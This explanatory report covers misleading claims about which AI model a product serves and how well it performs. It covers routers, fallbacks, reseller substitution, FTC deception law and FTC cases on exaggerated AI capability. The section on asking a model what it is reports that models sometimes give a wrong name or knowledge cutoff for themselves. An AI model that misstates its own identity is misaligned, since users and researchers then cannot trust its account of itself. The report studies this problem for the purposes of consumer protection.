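# Misleading claims about which AI model a product uses and what it can do

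## What a model name does and does not tell a buyer

Companies sell AI services largely by the name of a model. A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer sets by training on text and other data, plus the software that uses those numbers to turn a question into an answer. People pay for a product built around the model, such as an app, a website or, for programmers, an API (an interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's). A product may run one model, several models, or a model from a different company. The buyer sees a name on the screen and the text that comes back.

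An identity claim is a statement, express or implied, about which model produces a product's answers or who made that model, such as a menu entry reading "Claude Opus 5.5". A capability claim is a statement about what the product can do or how well it does it. Buyers infer a product's capabilities from the model's name because test results, reviews and safety reports are published under model names. This inference works only if the model that produced the answer (the served model) is the one the user selected or expected (the requested model), and it ran in roughly the same way as when it was tested.

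### One request, step by step

In ChatGPT, the name GPT-6 covers two models. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol answers at the thinking levels from Instant to Extra High, while GPT-6 Astra answers at the Pro level. The same page tells users that Sol "is not labeled Sol" in the menu. If a subscriber leaves the menu on "Latest", OpenAI switches the selection to newer models as it releases them.

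Even a fuller name may not tell a buyer which version a product uses. In August 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chats but not in Work and Codex, its products for longer tasks and for programming. OpenAI disclosed both facts in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), but the same name then referred to two versions. Different names can also refer to the same model, as with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as "the same underlying model".

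Before sending a user's question to a model, the app adds hidden text called the system prompt, which gives instructions on tone, formatting and what to refuse. Anthropic publishes the main prompts for the Claude apps in *System Prompts*, revises them from time to time, and does not apply them to its API. A revised prompt can therefore change how a product behaves even if the model stays the same, and the same model can behave differently in two products.

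A product may also use a router, software that chooses which model or setting answers each request. In mid-2026, ChatGPT's default could pass a hard question from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.5 Thinking, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, the app might show no sign of the extra reasoning when it was brief. The business version can still add reasoning while "Instant" is selected, which, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, may use up the customer's reasoning allowance.

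Those switches use more computation, whereas a fallback is a switch to another, usually weaker, model when the user hits a limit, something breaks or a safety filter is triggered. In mid-2026, a Plus subscriber who sent 160 messages in three hours dropped to a "mini" version until the limit reset. Sometimes the customer could not have picked the substitute model. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users of GPT-5.4 Thinking and kept it out of the model menu.

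Safety filters can also change which model answers a request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for restricted tasks or harmful output and send flagged requests to a less capable model. With Claude Opus 5.5, flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 and flagged hacking requests go to Opus 4.8. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a user can trigger one without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's own apps then show a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

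That notice can disappear when a user reaches the model through another company's product. Cursor is a code editor that offers models from several developers. In a thread on its forum, *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a reply written for the company said that Anthropic's filter might pass a request to Opus 4.8 while Cursor still showed Fable 5. The user could see the switch only in the usage or billing breakdown. The reply added that Cursor charged each part at the rate of the model that did the work, so the user was not overcharged.

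Buyers depend on the seller's word for which model produces the text. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of resellers, reports one that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers carried the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B. That is a far smaller open-weight model, which others can run because its developer has published the parameters. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes partial substitution, in which a provider answers only a fraction of requests with a cheaper model and bills them all at the advertised rate.

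Even when a product uses the model it names, two settings can affect the quality of its answers. The first is reasoning effort, which is how much computation the model may use before it replies. More effort does not always produce better answers, and an effort level means little unless the buyer also knows which model it applies to. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* advises customers that Astra at Low effort can outperform Sol at High. The second setting is numerical precision. A provider can store each parameter in 16 bits or round it to 8 or 4. This rounding, called quantisation, cuts the memory needed by half or three quarters but sometimes reduces quality.

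*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of providers that offered the same named model at different declared precisions. From the text alone, it could separate the two providers of one Qwen model perfectly, but the two providers of DeepSeek-V3.2 only modestly (a score of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing). Each precision came from a different provider, so precision may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a buyer can get measurably different output from two providers that list the same model name.

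### How the two kinds of claim go wrong

A claim about which model a product uses is false if the product actually uses another firm's model, or an older or smaller model from the same firm. The claim can also be accurate but misleading if the named model runs with less computation than the buyer had reason to expect.

The older kind of misleading capability claim is AI washing, in which a seller invents or exaggerates an ability, or puts the word "AI" on a product that contains hardly any. A less obvious kind is a claim that was true of a different configuration. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that answers containing a factual error were about 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant on its own test of financial, medical and legal questions. The figure came from its announcement of the version for ordinary chats. Someone using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex that week saw the same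 name but had no good reason to think the figure applied there.

Advertising law covers claims about which model a product uses and what it can do. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim about a model can violate it by misleading customers about something material, meaning likely to affect their choice or conduct. Some evidence suggests that a model's identity matters to people in this way. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, surveyed users and found that a model misstating its identity reduced trust more than logical errors or inconsistent answers did. However, the survey measured stated trust, not purchases.

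### Why buyers cannot easily check

Economists call services "credence goods" when the buyer can hardly verify their quality or quantity, even afterwards. Car repair is the usual example. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) classifies paid model services as credence goods and points out that the market increasingly includes small providers with little reputation to lose.

Sending the same question twice and comparing the answers does little to show whether the model has changed, because an unchanged model will sometimes give conflicting answers. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the pick. At temperature 0 chance should play no part, but *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24%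 of repeated runs with GPT-4o mini and 9% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. At 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. Hardware is part of the reason. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the type of chip and the number of requests it handled together could shift the probabilities, mostly where no word was clearly the most likely.

People's judgments of quality also shift over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked votes on pairs of unchanged models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The share of English-language votes for "both are bad" averaged 17% across the sample and rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month. It also rose in every other language with enough votes to measure. One would therefore expect subscribers to feel that a service had got worse even if it had not changed.

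Buyers also can't reliably identify the newer model by which one they prefer. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found that human judges tended to prefer GPT-3.5's conversation to that of GPT-4o, its successor, which does better on most benchmarks. A follow-up look at 60 exchanges suggested that GPT-4o was wordier and less engaging.

The amount of work a model did can be harder to check than the quality of its answers. Some services have a model work through a problem several times, take the most common answer and charge for every attempt. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) proves that a provider can run unnecessary attempts and reorder them so that each one looks needed. The resulting record is statistically identical to an honest one, so no audit of it can reliably detect the extra attempts. The proof covers one way of billing and does not extend to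 identifying which model answered, for which outsiders do have usable tests. However, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgentProv* that a provider's hidden prompt can distort the text enough to make an honest provider look guilty on such tests.

### Asking the model what it is

Many users try to check which model they have by asking it. In *Are You Getting the Model You Paid For?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user had selected Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked for its knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data ends) and got April 2024. The user concluded that Cursor was serving the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Cursor denied in a reply. Another user then reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had also called itself Sonnet 3.5 when used directly through Anthropic's API. In *[Bug] Paying $250/month for Ultra*, a post on a Google forum, a user who had chosen Claude Opus 4.6 was angry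 that the model identified itself as Sonnet. These posts do not establish that anyone switched a model.

Most of a model's training text predates the model, so its developer must either train the name in or supply it in the system prompt. Anthropic's system prompt of April 2026 gave the model's name, Claude Opus 4.7, and its reliable knowledge cutoff, the end of January 2026. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked an earlier Claude model to identify itself through the API, without such a prompt, and it named Claude and Anthropic but no version. A dishonest seller could supply a false name in the same way.

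Cutoff dates are no better. *LLMLagBench* (2025) set the dates that developers publish beside the dates that models give when asked, and beside its own estimate, which looks for points where a model's knowledge of events falls away. Four of its entries:

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Latest break found by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | August 2023 |
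| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | April 2024 | September 2022 | March 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| Command R+ (Cohere) | July 2024 | January 2023 | February 2023 |

The Cursor user had matched April 2024 to the training cutoff the developer published for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that model gave September 2022 when asked directly. Claude Sonnet 4, the immediate predecessor of the model the user had selected, answered April 2024, so the evidence fits an honest service at least as well as a dishonest one. For the three Claude models, testing what a model knew came much closer to the published cutoff than asking it for the date, but for Command R+ the test missed by 17 months. Cutoffs are hard to test partly because a model may not have a single one. *Dated Data* (2024) found that models' knowledge of a particular source often stops well away from the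 advertised date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) lists no public cutoff to compare with for some models, including DeepSeek-V3.2.

The broadest count of how often models get their own name wrong is *Who do LLMs self-identify as?*, a survey of 190 models. Each model answered eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages, five times each, with no system prompt. The survey excluded providers that add hidden text of their own. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once. Across all models, about 8% of answers were wrong, but the median model erred in under 1% of its answers, so a minority of models accounts for most of the errors. English answers had the fewest errors, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave a wrong name only in Chinese.

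Although a wrong name is rare for a typical model, these rates don't support the forum complaints, because the survey counted an answer as wrong only if it named the wrong family. An Opus that called itself Sonnet passed as correct, and that is the kind of error the Cursor and Google users had seen. Some models also give the same wrong name very consistently, so a repeated wrong answer is not good evidence of a real switch, though *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity* treats it as a sign of one. When Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a wrong name, it is nearly always Claude. A correct name is therefore weak evidence too, since a reseller passing Kimi off as Claude could get the "right" answer from it.

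Researchers disagree about why some models misidentify themselves. Li and colleagues found the problem in 7 of 27 models in 2024 and, after comparing the models' outputs, attributed it to hallucination (confident invention) rather than copying. An earlier, smaller survey, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, gives more weight to training on a rival's outputs, which may pass on the rival's name along with its skills. That seems the better explanation for a model as consistent as Kimi, while hallucination seems better for models that give a dozen different names. Results also depend on how the models are asked. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested 16 models and got wrong identities in 0% to 82% of conversations, but they designed their prompts to cause such errors, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

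### Who relies on the name

Subscribers rely on a model name most directly, because plans at different prices differ in large part by which models they include. ChatGPT's free users get GPT-5.6 Luna and cannot select GPT-5.6 Sol. In ordinary chats, GPT-6 Astra comes only with the more expensive plans. Developers who build on an API test their software against a named model, and an unannounced change to the model behind that name can break something that worked the day before.

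The reliability of researchers' published findings about "GPT-5" depends on whether the service they used actually provided that model. *Real Money, Fake Models* asks researchers to record the service's exact web address, claimed version, date and price tier before collecting data, and to stop attributing results to the named model if the service fails the checks.

People who never chose the product can also be affected. *Dated Data* imagines a layperson who takes tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, unaware that its knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022. If an accountant asks the model instead, the client bears the same risk without ever seeing the model's name.

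## When a claim about an AI model is legally deceptive

Section 5, the main federal law against misleading advertising in the United States, does not mention AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, judges a claim about a chatbot by the same test as a claim about a mouthwash. The FTC (1983) set out that test in a letter to Congress that lawyers call the Deception Statement. Two commissioners dissented, but courts have relied on the statement ever since. Under it, a company's conduct is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

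1. The company makes a representation, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
2. The consumers it is likely to mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The misleading point is material to what those consumers choose or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that a customer lost money.

A claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Outlandish misreadings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, do not count. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. For example, programmers who buy access through an API may know that a model name ending in "latest"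 points to the newest version, but someone subscribing to a chatbot may well not know this.

The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because a company is unlikely to pay to advertise something its buyers don't care about. It presumes the same of implied claims that the seller intended, and of information about a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose, safety, effectiveness or cost. For other claims, it may need evidence of materiality, such as a survey or proof that the product costs more than a similar one without the advertised feature. A claim can be material even if buyers have no good reason for their preference, so the FTC need not show that the AI model they want is better than the alternative.

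### Express and implied claims

An express claim states its meaning outright, such as a menu entry that names a model. An implied claim is one that reasonable people would take from an advertisement even though it isn't stated there. The FTC judges the overall impression, so an advertisement can make a false claim even if every statement in it is accurate.

The leading case on implied claims involved Kraft's advertisements for processed cheese slices. In the 1980s, Kraft advertised that each slice had five ounces of milk, and linked the milk to the calcium that children need. Kraft did use five ounces per slice, but about 30% of the calcium was lost in processing. The FTC found that the advertisements implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk. It found that some also implied that Kraft's slices had more calcium than imitation slices, most of which had about the same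 amount.

Kraft argued that the FTC's commissioners could not know what consumers inferred from an ad without a survey. Flaum (1992), writing for a federal appeals court in *Kraft, Inc., Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent*, rejected that argument. The FTC may rely on its own reading if an implied claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". Implied claims range from the obvious to the barely discernible. For the less obvious ones, the FTC needs outside evidence, and a consumer survey is the most convincing kind. Flaum conceded that commentators had made a compelling case for routinely using such evidence, but held that the law did not require it.

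In the same case, the FTC considered a Kraft advertisement that showed children posing for a class photograph. The commissioners refused to find that it implied Kraft's slices were better than imitation slices, because it did not mention imitation slices. By the same reasoning, an app that only names its model does not imply that the model is better than its rivals.

### Puffery and fine print

Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that ordinary consumers do not take it seriously, and the FTC generally does not challenge it. But the same words can be legally deceptive in some contexts. A company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" argued that the phrase was puffery. The FTC disagreed because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable.

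In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on AI. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, classes AI companies' slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery. Sayyed contrasts them with claims that a test could prove false, such as a claim that an AI product detects weapons. Naming the model behind a product is also a factual claim, because either that model produced the answer or another one did.

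A seller usually cannot correct a false headline with a disclaimer in small type. Many people read only the headline, and in a case against the supermarket chain Giant Food, the FTC agreed that few if any readers would bother with the disclaimer. Kraft eventually added a line to its advertisements giving the correct figure, 70% of the calcium in five ounces of milk, but the judge who first heard the case within the FTC found the line too confusing and inconspicuous to correct the impression. Telling buyers the truth before they pay may not help either, because attracting them with a false claim can itself break the law.

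The rule has exceptions. Fine print can be enough for a minor qualification. In one case the FTC accepted that the body of an advertisement had corrected a possibly misleading headline, because people had to read the text to enter the contest.

### The evidence a seller must hold

A seller must have evidence for an objective claim before making it. This substantiation requirement comes from the FTC's 1972 *Pfizer* decision. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note, calls the decision a "headache for advertisers" because a claim made without a reasonable basis breaks Section 5 even if it turns out to be true. Hobbs, who helped draft the opinion as an adviser to the FTC's chairman, recalls that it rested on the ban on unfair practices. The FTC later explained that lacking substantiation can also be deceptive, because an objective claim implies that the seller has grounds for it,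 and a seller with no grounds gives buyers a false impression.

How much evidence is enough depends partly on what the advertisement promises. If it refers to proof, with a phrase such as "studies show" or a picture of people in lab coats, the FTC expects the seller to have at least that level of support, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2011) explains. For a claim that does not mention proof, the FTC weighs six factors:

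- the type of product
- the type of claim
- the benefit of the claim if it is true
- the harm if it is false
- how easily the seller could obtain evidence
- how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable

*POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (Srinivasan, 2015) applied these rules to a pomegranate juice company that had spent more than $35 million on medical research. POM advertised a 30% decrease in arterial plaque, based on a study with ten patients drinking juice and nine in a comparison group. Two larger studies, of 73 and 289 patients, found no significant difference, but POM kept advertising the first without mentioning them. It also promoted a study of erectile function in which men reported somewhat better results after drinking juice when asked a single question about their own experience. POM left out the results of the study's scientifically validated questionnaire,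 which showed no significant effect. The appeals court upheld the FTC's finding of deception but narrowed the order so that POM needed one randomised trial, not two, before making any claim to treat or prevent a disease.

An AI company can select results in the same way, by testing a model on many benchmarks and advertising only the ones where it did well. Under the reasoning in *POM*, a genuine score could mislead if the company presented it as proof of general ability and left out contrary results. The score should also come from the configuration being sold, since a test at high reasoning effort is weak evidence of how a product performs at low effort.

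### Half-truths and silence

The rules on when an omission is deceptive come largely from the FTC commissioners' explanation in *International Harvester Co* (1984). The company sold gasoline tractors that could spray hot fuel from a loosened cap. It knew of the danger for many years but did not warn owners effectively until 1980, when it wrote to about 630,000 customers and offered them a free replacement cap.

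A half-truth is a statement that misleads because the seller leaves out a qualification. The makers of Geritol, a vitamin and iron tonic, advertised it as a remedy for tiredness without disclosing that most tiredness isn't caused by a lack of vitamins or iron. Silence can also amount to a false claim because of how a product looks, how it is sold or what people expect of any product of its type. The FTC has acted against companies that didn't disclose that their new-looking goods were used or that their books were abridged. In a hypothetical example from the FTC, the maker of an economy car with a top speed of 35 miles an hour would have to disclose the limit, because buyers assume that any car can reach 55.

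A pure omission is silence in circumstances that give the silence no meaning. The FTC does not treat it as deceptive, even if some buyers already hold a false belief that the seller could have corrected. People can be wrong about almost anything, and an advertisement that corrected every possible mistake would be unreadable. The commissioners also reasoned that pure omissions seldom reflect a deliberate choice, so the FTC can't assume that requiring disclosure would do more good than harm. They treated Harvester's silence as a pure omission and found it unfair rather than deceptive. They issued no order because the company had by then given an adequate warning.

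A company that names one model but does not disclose that another answers some requests has told a half-truth. A company that sells "an AI writing assistant" and names no model has probably made a pure omission, unless the price or the setting leads buyers to assume something about the model. The FTC has sometimes required proof of such assumptions. It dismissed a complaint about unmarked crafts sold in Alaska because its lawyers had not shown that buyers thought Alaska Natives had made them. It was more willing to infer what buyers would assume about a late-model used car priced close to a new one, and held that the dealer should have disclosed that the car had been used as a rental or driving-school car. An expensive AI plan that names no model is arguably more like the car, but the FTC would be wise to survey buyers about what they assume.

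### The separate test for unfairness

A practice that misleads no one can still violate Section 5 if it is unfair. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that the practice does consumers substantial harm, or probably will, and that they have no reasonable way to avoid it. The harm must also be greater than any benefit the practice brings to consumers or competition. The FTC described deception as a "streamlined subset" of unfairness. Because deception has no benefits worth weighing, the FTC can skip the cost-benefit analysis that an unfairness case requires.

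Because subscribers and developers have difficulty checking which model answered, the FTC would find it easier to show that they could not avoid the harm. The agency used similar reasoning when it required sellers of home insulation to test their products by a set method and disclose the results. Buyers had no standard measurement for comparing products, so they could not protect themselves by shopping carefully.

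### A worked example: "Model X Pro"

Suppose an app sells a subscription called "Model X Pro" for $20 a month. Its router sends 30% of requests to a smaller model without telling users. The company also offers a plan with only the smaller model for $8.

The FTC would begin with what the name conveys. The company might argue that "Model X Pro" is the name of a plan, and that most answers do come from that model. Even if the FTC agreed, the claim that Model X Pro writes every answer would still be implied, though not express. That implied claim is probably clear enough for the FTC to find without a survey if nothing on the sales page suggests that the product uses more than one model.

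The company might add that reasonable users expect some switching, since well-known chatbots change models when a subscriber reaches a usage limit. But users who know about such limits may not expect a switch on 30% of ordinary requests, and the FTC needs to show only that a significant minority do not. Common industry practice is also a weak defence. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Algoma Lumber Co.* (1934), an early Section 5 case, manufacturers had sold a yellow pine as "California white pine" for more than thirty years, apparently without meaning to deceive. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this did not excuse them, because the public had not come to accept the new meaning of "white pine" as firmly as the old one.

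The FTC could presume that the claim is material, because the model is a central characteristic of a product named after it. Kraft tried to show that its claim was immaterial with a survey in which only 1.7% of respondents would have stopped buying the slices after learning about the lost calcium. Flaum sided with the FTC, which pointed out that 71% of respondents in Kraft's surveys had called calcium very or extremely important to their decision to buy. Sales had also risen although the slices cost about 40% more than imitations. The app company could produce a survey in which subscribers said they cared about good answers and not about which model wrote them, but the $12 difference between the plans would be evidence that the claim was material.

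A company could not defend itself just by showing that the smaller model's answers were as good. The lumber manufacturers argued that their pine was nearly equal to white pine. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this on the facts and added that the substitution would be wrong even if the woods were equal, because the public "is entitled to get what it chooses". But a difference that would not affect anyone's choice is immaterial, so a company that swapped one version of a model for a nearly identical one might escape liability.

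The case changes with the details:

- **The app labels every answer "Model X Pro".** On 30% of answers this is an express false statement. The FTC would need no survey to establish its meaning and could presume that it is material, which makes this the easiest version to prove. An accurate label on each answer, like the one Anthropic's apps show after a safety filter switches models, would stop the deception from continuing. It might not excuse the original sale, because the subscriber sees it only after paying.
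- **The terms of service reserve a right to substitute models.** This would probably not help. The FTC has rejected a similar defence even where buyers signed the contract that contained the disclosure, because salespeople had led some of them to ignore it. The FTC (2016) requires qualifying information to be prominent and unambiguous. A plain statement beside the price that a smaller model writes about a third of the answers would have a good chance of meeting that standard.
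- **The advertisement says only "our most advanced AI".** "Advanced" is vague, and the company could call the phrase puffery. But "our most" compares the company's own products, and the company knows which of its models is smaller and cheaper. A subscriber could reasonably understand the phrase as a promise of the top model. The FTC would probably need a survey to prove that a significant minority did so, and the outcome is hard to predict.

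The original facts could also support an unfairness case, although the FTC would have more to prove. If the extra $12 buys access to Model X Pro and subscribers don't get it for 30% of requests, each loses about $3.60 a month. With a million subscribers, that is roughly $43 million a year, and the FTC can treat small losses to many people as substantial. The company would answer that using the smaller model keeps the price down and the service running at busy times. Those are real benefits, but the company could provide them and still tell users about the switch.

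The FTC might not act even on a strong case. In its 1983 statement, it said it would look more closely before filing a deception complaint about a product that is cheap, often bought and easy to evaluate, since sellers of such products depend on repeat custom. Sayyed argues that many AI services fit this description because people use them constantly and can compare them side by side, but concedes that some outputs are harder to evaluate than others. The argument is weaker for identity claims than for capability claims, because a public benchmark can show how well Model X Pro performs but not which model answered a subscriber's question.

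### What the FTC can order

The FTC's basic remedy is an order to stop the deceptive practice. The agency can issue one after a hearing within the agency, or the company can agree to a consent order. These orders often cover more than the advertisement that prompted them. The order against Kraft covered all the company's cheeses and related products, including Philadelphia cream cheese, which was not part of the case.

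An order can also control how a company uses a name. In *FTC v. Royal Milling Co* (1933), the U.S. Supreme Court considered firms that blended flour but did not grind it, though their trade names suggested that they were millers. The Court recognised the names as valuable and let the firms keep them if they added qualifying words immediately beside them. But in *Algoma*, it agreed that only removing the word "white" would protect buyers. The app company would probably prefer the *Royal Milling* remedy, because it could keep selling "Model X Pro" with a line about the smaller model next to the name.

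Refunds are harder to get. For decades, the FTC used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to get federal court orders that made companies stop and repay customers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) authorises injunctions but not repayment. The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19 if a company has broken an FTC rule. Otherwise, it must first win a final order in its own administrative proceeding, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies can also agree to pay refunds in a settlement.

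The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement. Civil penalties, which could exceed $50,000 per violation by 2025, apply mainly to companies that break an existing order or knowingly break a rule. They can also apply to a company that knew the FTC had already ruled the same practice unlawful in a case against someone else.

The FTC can also use the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires companies that sell automatically renewing plans online to disclose all material terms before they take a customer's payment details. A violation counts as breaking an FTC rule, so it can lead to both refunds and penalties. Kim describes how the FTC used the act against the cash-advance app Cleo AI, which agreed to pay $17 million, partly over facts it had not disclosed at sign-up. If Model X Pro renews every month, the FTC could argue that the 30% substitution is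 a material term. The company would reply that "terms" means matters such as price and cancellation, not how the product works.

### Private lawsuits under California law

Consumers cannot sue under Section 5, which only the FTC enforces. They can sue under state consumer laws, and California's are especially important because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. Its three main statutes overlap:

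| Statute | What it prohibits | What a consumer can win |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Restitution and an injunction |
| False Advertising Law | Advertising that the seller knows, or should know, is untrue or misleading | Restitution and an injunction |
| Consumers Legal Remedies Act | A list of deceptive practices in consumer sales | Damages, including punitive damages, restitution, an injunction and legal fees |

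Under all three, courts generally ask whether a reasonable consumer would be misled, much as the FTC does. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act lists one practice that seems to fit the Model X Pro case closely: representing that goods are of a particular "style or model" when they are of another. But the legislature had physical products in mind, and that phrase covers goods, not services. A chatbot subscriber would do better to rely on the neighbouring words about a service's "standard, quality, or grade". Judges have also disagreed about whether the act covers software at all.

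Private plaintiffs have more to prove than the FTC. They must show that the deception cost them something, and a Model X Pro subscriber might have lost only a few dollars a month, so such a case makes financial sense mainly as a class action. They must also prove that the claim is false or misleading. A California appeals court held in *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio* (2003) that they cannot win merely by showing that the company lacked evidence for its claim, whereas the FTC can challenge a capability claim because the company never tested it. For an identity claim, the best proof of which model answered is usually in the company's own records, which a subscriber can normally demand only after filing a lawsuit.

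## The Federal Trade Commission's cases on exaggerated AI capability

In September 2024, the FTC announced five AI cases under the name Operation AI Comply. The law firm Reed Smith notes that three of them involved business-opportunity schemes, an old kind of fraud in which a seller promises buyers an income from a ready-made business. The other two were against DoNotPay, which sold an AI "robot lawyer", and Rytr, whose writing tool could produce customer reviews. The agency has since brought more cases about exaggerated AI claims, under both Democratic and Republican leadership.

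Most of these companies settled, usually without admitting or denying the allegations. The facts of the cases therefore come largely from the FTC, and no court has tested them at trial.

### Accuracy and performance

Workado, an Arizona company once called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that labels text as human- or machine-written. It promoted the tool mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing. From September 2023, customers could pay $49 a month for unlimited use. Until June 2024, its website advertised 98% accuracy, or 98.3% in some places.

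In its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the FTC traced the company's 98.3% figure to an undergraduate thesis on spotting machine-written academic text. Workado's detector used an open-source model that students in Norway had made for the thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published their test results. Workado ran no tests of its own. It took the figure from the students' results on academic text and advertised it for blog posts and marketing copy. It also said that the detector worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the only machine-written text in the model's training data came from ChatGPT.

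The students had also tested the model on non-academic text, where it did much worse. Its best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC's announcement of the case gave 53.2% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, and Chris Mufarrige, who heads the agency's consumer protection bureau, said that the product "did no better than a coin toss".

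That overstates the case. If the test used equal numbers of human and AI texts, the two figures imply that the model judged about 96% of the human texts correctly, while a coin toss would misclassify half of them. The detector's main weakness was that it missed nearly half of the machine-written text. Workado's claim was far from true by either figure, but the FTC should be as careful with accuracy figures as it expects advertisers to be.

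The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. The company may not make any claim about how well an AI detector works unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must keep that evidence and send the FTC compliance reports. Under the proposed version described in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado also had to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim, so that a buyer could see that a score came from research abstracts. The company also had to email its customers a letter that the FTC had drafted. According to the news site CyberScoop, the letter includes the sentence "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims."

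Mistaken beliefs about how well a product works can hurt people who never bought it. Evolv, which sells walk-through scanners to schools and other public places, advertised that its AI could find all weapons while ignoring harmless items such as laptops. The FTC sued the company in November 2024. The agency's evidence included a school's scanner that missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. When the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%.

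Evolv denied wrongdoing, as *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing* reported, but agreed to a court order. The order forbids unsupported claims about detecting weapons with AI. It also covers claims about false alarms and comparisons with metal detectors, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*. Certain schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them.

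This right to cancel divided the commissioners. Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but objected to letting schools leave multi-year contracts. Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in 2025, called it a "closer question" whether the remedy counted as an injunction, the only kind of order the Supreme Court's *AMG* decision left available under Section 13(b). He reasoned that the remedy looked like an injunction because it required Evolv to send notices and stop collecting certain fees. A company that sold annual AI subscriptions under a false description might face a similar order, which could be worth more than a small refund to a customer with years left on a contract.

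The FTC has also relied on public benchmarks. IntelliVision advertised its facial recognition software as among the most accurate on the market and free of racial and gender bias. In December 2024, the agency alleged that the company lacked evidence for these claims and that its software did not rank among the top 100 algorithms in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. IntelliVision also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC said the company had used pictures of about 100,000 real people and generated variants of them. Under the order, IntelliVision needs reliable testing before it makes claims about the software's accuracy or its performance for different groups.

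The company accessiBe sold website owners a plug-in and claimed that its AI could make any site meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a published technical standard for making websites usable by disabled people. In January 2025, the FTC alleged that the plug-in failed to fix basic features such as menus, headings and tables, and that accessiBe had presented paid articles as independent reviews. The company may no longer claim that its automated products can make any website comply with the guidelines unless it can prove the claim.

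### Replacing a lawyer or a sales team

DoNotPay called its product "the world's first robot lawyer" and invited customers to use it to draft legal documents. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's and had not hired lawyers to check it. A claim that a chatbot is as good as a lawyer is harder to test than a claim that it is 98% accurate. The FTC did not have to determine how good the chatbot was, however, because a seller must have evidence for an objective claim before making it. The agency also said that another feature, which was supposed to find legal violations on a small business's website using only an email address, did not work.

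The January 2025 order forbids DoNotPay from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim. The company could still describe what the chatbot does, such as drafting a letter to dispute a parking ticket.

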